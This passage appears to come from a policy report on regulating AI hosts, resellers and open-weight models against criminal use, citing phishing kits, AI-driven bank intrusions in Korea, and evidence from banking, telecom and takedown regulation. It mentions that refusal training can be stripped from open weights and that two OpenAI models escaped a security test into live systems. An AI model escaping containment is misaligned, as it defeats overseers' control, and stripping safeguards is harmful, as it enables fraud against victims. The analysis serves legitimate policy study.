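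Export controls would fall on the kit seller rather than the company that hosts the model, because a model that can write exploits among many other things is not specially designed to write them. A seller who had retrained a model on malware, as the maker of the first WormGPT said he had, might have "modified" it for that purpose. Britain's control list has the same entries, so a seller in London who sent such a kit to buyers abroad without a licence could be committing an export offence. Prosecutors would have little reason to bring that charge, since selling the kit is already a crime.

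Country rules work badly on these cases, as a comparison of where the people were makes clear.

| Case | Where the people were | What a rule based on country would have done |
|---|---|---|
| EvilTokens | Police arrested the two alleged operators in London | Let them through |
| Storm-2139 | Named defendants appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and Microsoft traced another person to Illinois | Barred some of them on paper, but they used stolen keys |
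| State-sponsored group using Claude Code in 2025 | China | Barred them, as Anthropic's terms of service already did |

If BIS had put GPT-4o-mini and both Llama models on the control list, it might have included an exception like the one for cybersecurity. Two private customers in Britain would have qualified for that exception unless the hosts had reason to know what the customers were doing. The control would therefore have made no difference until somebody at OpenAI or Groq saw evidence of what they were doing, and a host with that evidence can close the account without knowing anyone's nationality.

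The Chinese case is the strongest argument for export controls on hosted models, because the customer was the kind of user that export law exists to stop. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but the group got accounts anyway. A legal ban would have exposed Anthropic to penalties if it had been careless, and perhaps brought more help from American intelligence agencies, which may know which front companies to look for. The ban itself would not have made the group's false identities easier to spot.

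Sorting customers by nationality also harms particular people. A host's systems would not be able to tell a Nigerian student in Manchester from a British kit seller on the same street, and a rule that treated the student as the greater risk would overstate the student's risk and understate the seller's. Such a rule would also put American hosts at a disadvantage in allied countries, where companies would wonder whether a US government order could cut off their tools overnight.

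### Parts worth borrowing

Some parts of export control don't depend on borders. The most useful is the condition in the cybersecurity exception, which depends on whether a system's owner has agreed to what the customer is doing. That consent is also what distinguishes a penetration tester from a criminal intruder. The condition's wording fits EvilTokens, because reading a victim's stolen mail affects the confidentiality of information without the owner's authorisation. A legislature could require every AI host to stop serving any customer, domestic or foreign, when it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer is working on other people's systems or data without permission.

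"Reason to know" would need a definition, and export law has a developed one. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards what it has seen or avoids finding out. BIS also lists red flags, such as a customer who is evasive about how they will use a product, a customer whose business has no obvious need for it, a buyer who turns down routine training, or a shipping firm named as the final destination. A company that sees a red flag must resolve it before going ahead. If there are none, the company can normally take its customer's word. BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from sharing information.

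An equivalent list for API accounts might include:

- a customer who describes one business while its requests come from another;
- standing instructions that ask how easy a mailbox's owner would be to deceive;
- mail from hundreds of unrelated companies, with no explanation of how the customer got it;
- several accounts whose requests all arrive through the same server.

Accessory liability gives companies an incentive not to monitor their customers. The rule against self-blinding would weaken that incentive but not remove it, because a company with no monitoring at all, and no policy of avoiding bad news, might still comply. Most red flags, like most alarms, would come from honest customers, so a provider should question a customer before closing the account. An accounting firm, for example, can explain in one email whose mail it is processing.

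Export-control duties on resellers would transfer too. American export rules follow an item after the first sale, so a distributor in Dubai who resells an American chip to Russia also breaks American law. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on chip exports, makes licences conditional on buyers checking their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. An AI provider could likewise sell to resellers only on condition that they screen their customers, pass the condition on, and cut off anyone the provider has traced to a kit. The November regulation's rule on later changes of use is a sensible addition, because an honest reseller can change owners or start dealing with disreputable people after its first check. None of these measures would affect unauthorised resellers.

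Export law also has public lists of people and companies that exporters must refuse to supply or need a licence to supply. In November 2021, BIS added NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, to its Entity List. Entries are based on conduct, so they can include companies in friendly countries. The government decides who is listed and lets them ask for removal, which answers some objections to a private blacklist run by AI companies. But a list works only on known names, and EvilTokens' alleged operators became publicly known through their arrest, when the service was no longer running.

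Prior licensing would not work for ordinary API access because it suits a few large, slow transactions. It might also suit a handful of very capable models that a provider sells only to customers it has already vetted, as Anthropic does with its top tier of security access. Deemed-export rules fit worst, because they guard against a foreign employee carrying knowledge home, while a kit seller wants the model's output, such as a finished email.

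Two members of Congress have proposed a smaller change that would involve the export agency without requiring licences. The Cloud Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on 26 June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer presented it as giving companies the legal clarity to report, which hosts worried about the Stored Communications Act lack. The bill concerns China and rented chips. To help against criminal kits, it would need to cover hosts that sell access to models and let them report fraudsters in any country, including the United States.

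## Open-weight models and who can be regulated after release

Customer checks, abuse monitoring and export licences all depend on a company that can refuse further requests. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer refuse anyone who has a copy. A legislature that wants to stop kit sellers from using open-weight models therefore has to regulate other companies and people in the supply chain.

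### What publication removes

Anyone who has the files for a Llama model can run it with free software, without an account or API key. Meta's official download pages ask for a name, date of birth, country and affiliation, but other people have reposted the files without such a form.

A kit seller's requests to a self-hosted model also stay on the seller's machine, so when a researcher publishes a kit's instructions, no provider has stored requests to search for matches.

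A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to cut off users' access. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every user on the day it received the Commerce Department's letter. Meta could not do that with Llama 3.1. Nor could it fix the copies criminals already have, since they have no reason to install a better version if Meta publishes one.

Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and hosts often add separate filters that check the text. Someone who runs a model at home can leave out the filters, and researchers have repeatedly shown that people who hold the weights can cheaply remove most of the refusals while keeping the model's other abilities nearly intact. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) studied more than 8,000 public repositories of models altered this way. Many people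 who download them are novelists or hobbyists. A kit like EvilTokens hardly needs such a model, because an ordinary one will translate and summarise mail.

### Who is still within reach

The developer has the most control just before release, so that is the best time to impose duties on it. A law could require it to test what a criminal could do with the model after removing the safeguards. OpenAI ran such a test before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and the copies still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI was already selling. A developer can also offer a model through its own API for a few months, study how people abuse it, and then publish the weights.

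Testing works better for dangerous capabilities than for fraud, because a developer cannot remove a model's ability to write a polite payment request without ruining the model for legitimate users. Licence terms add little protection. Meta's licence forbids fraud, but that only gives Meta a contract claim against someone it would first have to find.

Repositories store files for the public to download. The best known for AI models is Hugging Face, while Microsoft's GitHub mainly holds program code. A repository fits the safe harbours far better than an AI host does, because it stores what its users upload and writes nothing itself. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, it must let people report illegal files, and it risks losing its exemption from liability if it ignores a clear warning. In the US, Section 230 would block many claims against it. A general-purpose model is unlikely to count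 as an illegal file, though one whose page advertised it for fraud might.

Removing a model from a repository achieves little once people have copied it. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive message board. People had already downloaded it more than a thousand times, and copies stayed available elsewhere.

A company that hosts open-weight models for other people has accounts and logs and can cut off access, just as OpenAI can with its own models. EvilTokens used Llama models through Groq, which could have asked its customer for a passport, searched for the kit's instructions or closed the account. Exempting "open models" as a class would needlessly give up these controls, so any duty should depend on whether a company sells access to a model, whatever the model's licence.

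Someone who wants to avoid AI hosts but lacks suitable hardware can run an open-weight model on a rented server. The rental company knows who pays, which chips the customer uses and how heavily. It doesn't normally inspect what customers run, and most would object if it did, so it cannot tell a fraud operation from a legitimate chatbot. But unlike a shop that sells gaming computers, it can keep a record of who rented the machine and shut it off when a court or a well-documented complaint identifies it.

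The kit seller remains liable under the laws against supplying criminal tools, whichever model the kit contains. Self-hosting hides the seller's use of AI, but the seller still has to advertise, collect payments and keep a control panel online. Microsoft seized EvilTokens' websites and Coinbase traced its income without needing a copy of what the kit had sent to a model.

### The Korean bank intrusions

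In autumn 2026, attackers broke into a series of South Korean financial companies. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported that at least 68,000 people were exposed at seven or more institutions. By 22 October, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 companies affecting about 100,000 people, according to *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026). Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people and Yegaram Savings Bank one affecting 40,000. The attackers mostly got in through side systems, including a service where loan brokers checked the progress of applications and another that let a bank's employees work from their phones.

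The main evidence about the AI comes from *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, which the American security company CrowdStrike published on 7 October 2026. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) gives a full account of it. CrowdStrike linked the attacks it examined to a single internet address. The server at that address ran ARTEX, the framework that other attackers had used to hunt for credentials on GitHub, and a publicly readable folder held Chinese-language instructions telling a model how to conduct penetration tests. Those instructions led to a second server, in Hong Kong, where the attacker had left open more folders containing ARTEX's settings and saved Claude Code sessions.

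ARTEX is open-source software, not an AI model. It connects to outside models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). The attacker's copy relied mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. For some Claude Code sessions, the attacker used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and xAI's Grok 4.6.

It is harder to say what Anthropic could have seen. Users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, and Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes that the reported findings do not establish which model answered in the attacker's other sessions. News reports describe the attacker asking "Claude" where criminals sell stolen Korean data, but the answer may have come from a model that Anthropic neither trained nor ran. Anthropic could refuse only requests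 that reached its own computers. It did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller. Although DeepSeek and Zhipu have both published the weights of earlier models, the attacker apparently bought access as any customer would, rather than running a downloaded model. A company could therefore have closed the account, but it might not have done so, since a reseller of this kind may ask no questions and operate beyond the reach of Korean courts.

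When asked what the AI had enabled a fairly unskilled attacker to do, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Moon that it had done "all of it." That included finding flaws in websites and carrying out SQL injection, which means sending commands to a site's database through its web forms. Meyers also blamed the companies' poor security. A weaker model could probably have found a flaw of that kind on a public website too.

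The attacker had asked for help writing a CV, which gave an age of 26, a university in Guangdong and a location in that province. These details may be false. The attacker earlier gave a birth year of 2007, and a man who answered a phone number that CrowdStrike published said he knew nothing about the matter. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) lists the attacker's identity and the full extent of the breaches as unconfirmed.

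On 8 October ARTEX's developer, known on GitHub as Autumn-27, ended public releases because of the misuse, and the project's page came down (The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) quotes the announcement). *원본 막아도 복제·변종 50개 확산…中 AI 해킹도구 '아르텍스' 한국어판까지 등장* (최, 2026) reports that two weeks later the Korean security company AhnLab had found at least 50 copies and variants, five of them in Korean. AhnLab found attack files alongside one variant but had not confirmed any successful attack with them, and some of the copies were for legitimate security testing. People can copy model weights just as freely as ARTEX's code, although the files are larger.

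### The dispute over open and Chinese models

In *Papers at the Front Door*, Avis (2026) feared that the Korean hacks would give governments an excuse to demand identity papers from every AI user and to blame open source. The attacker could be traced through carelessly exposed folders, so Avis doubted that an identity register would have done better. That is a fair reading of this case, but it depends on the attacker's carelessness. A reseller that had checked its customers might have supplied a verified name, which would be more useful than a CV that conflicts with an earlier date of birth.

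On 14 October OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a summit in Dublin that companies using cheap Chinese models should think about security and would do better with Western models for cyber work. *OpenAI's CFO says firms using Chinese AI models are risking security* (Constantin, 2026) contrasted her warning with the break-ins by OpenAI's own models at four Australian agencies. *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (Global Times, 2026), from Chinese state media, quoted an expert who thought access permissions and data isolation mattered more than the developer's nationality. Both sides had a stake in the argument, but the expert's point fits the Korean evidence, because the attacker there used two Chinese models and an American one.

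That month the US Department of Homeland Security also told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on them, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). Removing them may protect the agencies' data, but it doesn't stop a criminal in another country from using DeepSeek against a bank.

Reported Korean measures have focused on the victims' defences. In *Fines won't fix problem*, Lee (2026) interviewed Lim Jong-in of Soongsil University, who thinks companies cannot handle such threats alone and so wants a task force led by the president's office and an open security platform. Financial regulators plan to change banks' security rules, which is relevant to the argument for using open-weight models in defence.

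### Lighter duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties but not the last two. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and publish the weights together with information about the model's architecture and use.

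The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk". The act presumes this when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold that triggers incident reports. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks and protect it against theft, even if anyone can download it. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which puts it above the threshold, unlike the smaller ones in EvilTokens.

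Meta may not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 exclude licences that restrict use once a company has a certain number of users, and Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines give someone who modifies a model a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. A kit seller who strips out a model's refusals uses a tiny fraction of that.

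The act separately exempts complete AI systems released under free licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules. This exemption could cover a tool like ARTEX. The new Product Liability Directive likewise excludes free software that nobody supplies commercially.

These exemptions do very little harm to fraud victims. A file describing how Meta trained Llama would not have helped anyone find the operators of EvilTokens. The larger gap is that the act's duties for general-purpose models fall on their developers, so a host like Groq that runs somebody else's model does not have these duties, whether or not the model is open.

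### Published material and free speech in the United States

American export rules do not cover published software or information, with a few exceptions, mainly for some encryption software. Material counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. The exporter then needs no licence and has no customer to check.

Under the January 2025 export controls, which were not enforced, an American company would have needed a licence to send certain unpublished weights to a single customer in India, but not to publish the same weights for anyone to download. The controls also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since restricting it would achieve little when a better model was freely available.

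The exclusion exists partly because science depends on open publication and partly because the First Amendment protects free speech. The main First Amendment cases come from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, but the government required a licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was expression. It held that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the government loosened its rules before a new ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

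The government's best precedent is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a program that bypassed the copy protection on DVDs. The appeals court in New York accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did when run.

Supporters of open release argue that researchers publish weights to share results, that other scientists study them, and that requiring a licence to publish them is what the *Bernstein* panel condemned. Opponents answer that people read source code, but nobody reads billions of numerical parameters, which mainly make a computer do something. The courts have not settled this. If they followed *Corley*, the government would still have to show that a restriction served a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A ban on publishing small models because criminals use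 them to translate stolen mail would probably fail, but a limit on models that can break into power grids would have a better chance.

The free-speech argument is stronger for the publisher of a model than for a company that sells access to it. A rule requiring Groq to identify its customers would not stop Meta from publishing anything.

### Would duties on hosted models only move the problem?

People who oppose duties on hosted models often say that criminals will simply switch to open ones. The argument has several steps:

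1. Customer checks and monitoring make hosted models slower, dearer or riskier for kit sellers.
2. Open-weight models are available to kit sellers in ways that the duties do not affect.
3. These models are good enough for the crimes.
4. Kit sellers have the money and skill to run them.
5. Most kit sellers would therefore switch rather than give up.
6. After they switch, victims are no safer, and investigators have lost the providers' logs.

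If all of this is true, the duties burden honest customers and benefit nobody. Supporters can accept that the duties would make hosted models less attractive to criminals, since that is the aim.

Whether kit sellers can use open-weight models to avoid these duties depends on how a legislature writes the law. If the duties apply only to developers that host their own models, a seller can avoid them by moving from OpenAI to Groq, which hosts open models developed by others. If they apply to every host, the seller needs a foreign host, an unauthorised reseller, stolen access or a private machine to get around them. A host can still observe the use in every case except the private machine.

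Open models are good enough for invoice fraud. EvilTokens ran on Llama models from 2024, so any lead closed models have today makes no difference to it.

The gap between open and closed models matters more for break-ins. On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months on general benchmarks, and that the best American open model trailed by about six. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. By that estimate, an open model could have matched by about July 2026 the hacking ability that the best hosted model had in late December 2025, when the attacks on Mexican government agencies began. Duties on hosted models therefore delay criminals' access to the most advanced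 hacking ability by about half a year, which is useful if companies spend that time repairing their systems.

Even this may overstate the advantage of hosted models to criminals. Someone who cannot pass Anthropic's checks for security work gets Claude with much of that work blocked. Many people in that position would choose a slightly weaker model that doesn't refuse. More effective safeguards on hosted models strengthen this reason to switch.

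If a chip able to run either of EvilTokens' Llama models rents for $2 an hour, two chips, one for each model, would cost about $20,000 over the service's seven months. That is far more than Groq's price of about $1,500 for having the small model read all 12,000 inboxes, but under 2 per cent of the $1.1 million that Coinbase traced to the operators. The strongest open models are much larger. At that rate, one that needed eight chips around the clock would cost about $11,700 a month, most of the roughly $14,000 a month that the first WormGPT earned. Sellers can pass some of this cost on to customers. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports prices of around €550 for a year's use of such tools and up to €5,000 for a private setup.

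For a seller who runs a model, money is probably a smaller obstacle than reliability and the risk of being traced. The model must keep working when a hundred buyers use it at once, and renting a server creates another account for investigators to find.

If self-hosting open-weight models were clearly the better choice for kit sellers, more of them would already be doing it, since providers close accounts even without a legal duty. Investigators have rarely confirmed self-hosting in the documented cases, which include some attackers who did not sell kits.

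| Who | Sold a kit? | Models | Where the models ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvilTokens | Yes | Two Llama models, GPT-4o-mini | Groq and OpenAI |
| WormGPT, Grok version | Yes | Grok | xAI |
| WormGPT, Mixtral version | Yes | Mixtral | Unknown |
| Xanthorox | Yes | Gemini and other commercial models | Their providers |
| Attacker of Korean banks | No | Mainly DeepSeek | Probably through a reseller |
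| Attacker known as knaithe | No | Mainly DeepSeek | Unknown |
| Kimsuky, a North Korean state group | No | Several, including local models | Partly on its own computers |

The case of an attacker called knaithe is the best evidence that safeguards push attackers to other models. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research arm, found that knaithe gave orders over Telegram to an agent running on DeepSeek. The agent then looked for targets, found exploits and attacked without further help. Knaithe had also set up four other Chinese model families and had barely used Western ones. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) attributes this to Western platforms refusing offensive tasks, while Unit 42 thinks the pattern fits somebody comparing products. Both explanations may be right. But other attackers use Western and Chinese models together, as in the campaign described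 in Paganini's *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2026).

Kimsuky has gone further. The Korean security company Genians found several signs that the group has used and experimented with local models, as reported in The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (August 2026). The newsletter writer cyberwarrior76 notes in *THE OFFLINE TURN* that this puts the group beyond the account bans, usage logs and filters that produced most of what outsiders know about criminals' use of AI, but regards it as an adaptation rather than a breakthrough. A state group has staff, patience and no customers to support, so its choice is a weak guide to what a two-person kit business would do. Investigators also learn least about the people who self-host well, so the table probably undercounts them.

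Some sellers would steal access instead. CrowdStrike (2026) describes a campaign that used hijacked access to send nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Such theft hurts innocent account holders, but the requests still pass through a provider, which can notice the surge.

The last step of the argument, that victims would be no safer, is the weakest. Moving to a private server takes money and time, and some sellers would not manage it. Displacement is usually partial in other kinds of crime as well. For fraud, the gain in safety may be small, because the models are cheap and easy to run. Providers would lose the logs of sellers who move, but this matters only where a provider would have looked at them.

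Some people argue that if open models make duties on hosted ones pointless, governments should restrict the publication of open models. That would raise First Amendment problems in the United States, and according to Raschka's figures the best open model comes from China, where neither Congress nor the European Commission makes the rules. If only Western developers were restricted, criminals could still use the Chinese models, while other users would lose access to the Western ones.

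### Open weights in defence and research

Open-weight models help defenders partly by letting them keep sensitive data in-house. A hospital investigating a break-in may not want to send patient records or a list of its unrepaired flaws to another company. Korean banks face a stricter limit, because the government has required them to separate their internal networks from the outside since a cyberattack in 2013. A bank could load an open-weight model onto a separated network without connecting it to anything outside. *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026) reports that regulators granted temporary exemptions for AI security tools in June 2026 and now plan to replace the separation rules in stages. Experts told the paper that moving too early could create new weaknesses.

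Open models also protect defenders against suddenly losing a tool. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 in June 2026, organisations that used it for security work had to wait two weeks or more for access. Nobody can withdraw a model that a hospital has already downloaded. Avis gives the European example of Kolibri, a model that the German company Aleph Alpha published in October 2026 for public bodies and companies that don't want their data in American or Chinese clouds.

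Independent security researchers who are denied restricted access to hosted models can use an open-weight model to examine malware without asking permission.

Scientists need a model's weights to study how it works internally, which they cannot do by reading its answers. They also need the weights to repeat experiments, because a hosted model may change or disappear. Much of what governments know about how easily safety training can be removed comes from studying models with published weights.

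Closed models are risky too. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a security test and got into Hugging Face's live systems, and *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes how this revived the argument over open and closed AI. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what criminals could already do with search engines, existing software and closed models. The marginal risk of one more small open model is close to zero for invoice fraud in 2026, but it could be large for a model that could find unknown flaws in power-grid software months before defenders had anything similar. The American telecommunications agency NTIA took a similar position in 2024, advising the government to monitor open models and be ready to act, but not to restrict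 them yet.

A duty on hosts would not affect most of these benefits. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model doesn't use a host's API, and a scientist who downloads the weights doesn't need an account with a host such as Groq. A duty on repositories to identify everyone who downloads a model would directly affect both, while a kit seller could avoid it by getting the files from someone who already had them.

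## What similar duties have achieved in other industries

No AI provider has been under a general duty to identify its customers long enough for anyone to measure the effect. The closest evidence comes from banks, phone companies and sellers of domain names and SIM cards, which have had comparable duties for years. Much of this evidence is weak because most researchers and regulators have compared figures from before and after a rule, and few have also looked at a similar market without the rule.

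### Banks

Nearly every country makes banks check their customers and report suspicions, under laws based on the Financial Action Task Force's standards. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, asks whether taxpayers get value for their money.

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) gives the harshest assessment, estimating that the rules affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. The estimate comes from dividing the criminal money intercepted by the total. In the passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or about $100 for every dollar intercepted.

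Other estimates are higher but still low. interest.co.nz cites a United Nations figure of 0.2 per cent from 2011 and a Europol figure of 1.1 per cent for Europe from 2016. The estimates differ so much partly because nobody knows how much criminals earn.

Intercepted money is also a poor measure of whether the rules serve their purpose, because a bank that scares off a fraudster has prevented a crime without recovering anything. Pol complains that governments never set a target for crime prevented, which leaves both supporters and critics unable to show whether the rules work.

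Figures on false alarms are more useful for AI providers. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, published a survey of 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports in a year. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. If that share held for all 19, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. The banks had an interest in making the system look wasteful, and police can use a report without contacting the bank. Even so, a legislature that wants AI hosts to report suspicions should expect most of the work to be spent checking honest customers.

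The best test of whether companies obey identity rules is an experiment by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, described in their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries, asking for a company that could not be traced to its owner. International standards require such firms to identify the owner, but 48 per cent of the replies did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all.

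The researchers varied the emails at random to see what changed the firms' behaviour. Reminding firms of the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra made firms less likely to ask for documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in the United States and Britain. A regulator could run the same test on AI hosts and resellers at little cost. Without such tests, these companies might mostly ignore a duty to verify customers.

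Bank rules have also caused honest people to lose their accounts. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 80 per cent of banks near the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for customer types with a high risk of money laundering, because those accounts drew extra scrutiny from regulators. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of about 250 money-transfer firms. One of them, Dahabshiil, carried much of the money that Somalis abroad send home, and it needed a court order to keep its account temporarily.

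Lawful resellers of AI access are in a similar position to the money-transfer firms, and hosts under a strict duty would probably drop the small resellers first.

### Phone companies

Illegal robocalls, automated calls that play a recording, often pass through several phone companies before reaching the victim. The TRACED Act of 2019 directed American regulators to make phone companies authenticate caller numbers and provided for a single industry group to trace illegal calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then required phone companies to file their plans against illegal calls in a public database. Since September 2021, phone companies have had to refuse calls from any company not listed there. Later rules also require them to vet whoever passes them calls, a duty similar to making AI providers vet their resellers.

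The clearest success came in July 2022, when the FCC ordered American phone companies to stop carrying calls from one operation selling car warranties. The operation had made more than five billion calls in three months of 2021. The FCC later reported that these calls had fallen by 99 per cent.

YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received 52.8 billion robocalls in 2024, slightly more than the 50.5 billion in 2021. Those totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders. The illegal share may have shrunk, since complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half over roughly the same period. Some fraudsters probably switched to text messages. Americans reported losing $470 million to text scams in 2024, more than five times the 2020 figure.

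The warranty order worked because investigators knew whose calls to block and every American phone company had to block them. This is better evidence for requiring all hosts to cut off a confirmed kit than for requiring them to vet every new customer.

### Domain names and SIM cards

In December 2009 the registry for China's .cn web addresses began to require identity documents and business licences from people registering a name. *On the Effects of Registrar-Level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko et al., 2011) compared registration records with collections of spam from the same period. The requirement largely drove spammers from .cn to Russian .ru addresses, but people went on receiving spam.

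Denmark's .dk domain registry tightened its identity checks in 2017. Danes could prove who they were with the national digital ID, and the registry asked for more proof from foreigners who looked risky. It reported that the share of .dk web shops suspected of selling counterfeit or pirated goods fell from nearly 7 per cent that year to well under 1 per cent by 2019. The registry was assessing its own policy, and its figures do not show whether the sellers moved to other domains.

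Most governments now require people to register SIM cards. In 2016 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, said there was no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime. Mexico began registering mobile users in 2009 and scrapped the register about three years later, after senators pointed to a 40 per cent rise in extortion calls during its first year. In 2023, investigators told the Philippine senate that they had registered a SIM card using a picture of a monkey.

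SIM registration has also cut people off. In April 2022 Nigeria ordered operators to block outgoing calls from about 73 million lines because their owners, few of whom can have been criminals, had not linked them to a national identity number.

### Taking down the criminal service instead

Governments can also take down the criminal service instead of regulating its suppliers. Takedowns don't burden honest customers, but the usual objection is that the service comes back. Researchers have tested this most carefully on attack-for-hire websites, which let anyone flood a website or a home connection with traffic for a few dollars a month.

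In December 2022 the FBI, with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest such services. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) draws on unusually good data about what followed. Police redirected the seized domains to a page run by the researchers, who could then log who still visited. The researchers also used four separate records of attacks and allowed for trends and seasons in the weekly counts.

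Twenty-five of the 48 services returned under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, but their traffic stayed 80 to 90 per cent lower than before. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent, then recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so that fall may overstate the effect of the seizures. Police seized 11 services in a second wave in May 2023. All 11 came back, and attacks did not measurably fall.

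The recovery probably came from new services and from competitors that the police had not touched. The two largest services, which by their own figures carried out more than half of all attacks, survived both waves. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) reports similarly disappointing results after police seized 15 sites in 2018. One service was running again within three days under a domain its owner had registered in advance, and victims noticed no improvement.

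Some smaller measures in the same market did well for their cost. Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning people who looked for these services that using them is a crime. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, a comparison that makes this evidence stronger than most. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

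Vu and colleagues also found that large criminal services sold attack capacity wholesale to smaller ones through APIs. Ten wholesalers received 97 per cent of the API traffic that reached the seized addresses. Within a week of the first seizure, the number of users sending such requests had fallen by more than 90 per cent. EvilTokens may have had a similar structure, with affiliates running panels under other brands, so removing the operator at the top could disable several kits at once.

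*Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) is more positive about repeated takedowns than the six-week figure suggests. It argues that turning these services from casual tools for teenagers into niche products for committed criminals would be a win. Kits such as EvilTokens attract buyers who can't build an attack themselves, and those buyers may be the easiest to discourage.

### Three phishing takedowns

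Microsoft and its partners have moved against phishing services several times since 2025. In September 2025 Microsoft seized 338 websites belonging to RaccoonO365. In January 2026 it disrupted RedVDS, which rented out cheap virtual computers that criminals used to send phishing emails. On 4 March 2026 Europol announced an operation against Tycoon 2FA that involved police from six countries and seized 330 domains.

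Tycoon 2FA sold phishing pages that sat between the victim and the real sign-in page. The pages passed on the victim's password and security code, then copied the session cookie, the small file that keeps a browser signed in. Tycoon 2FA accounted for 62 per cent of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked in mid-2025, according to CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*.

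Three companies measured the effect of the takedown, and their figures look contradictory.

| Who counted | What they counted | Before | March 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Tycoon activity against its customers | Early 2026 level | 25% of that level on 4 and 5 March, then back to it | None after March |
| Okta | Phishing attempts against its customers | 885 in the month before | 1,470 from the takedown to the end of the month | 631 in April |
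| Microsoft | Emails linked to Tycoon | About 15.1 million a month in late 2025 | Down 15% on February | 1.2 million in June |

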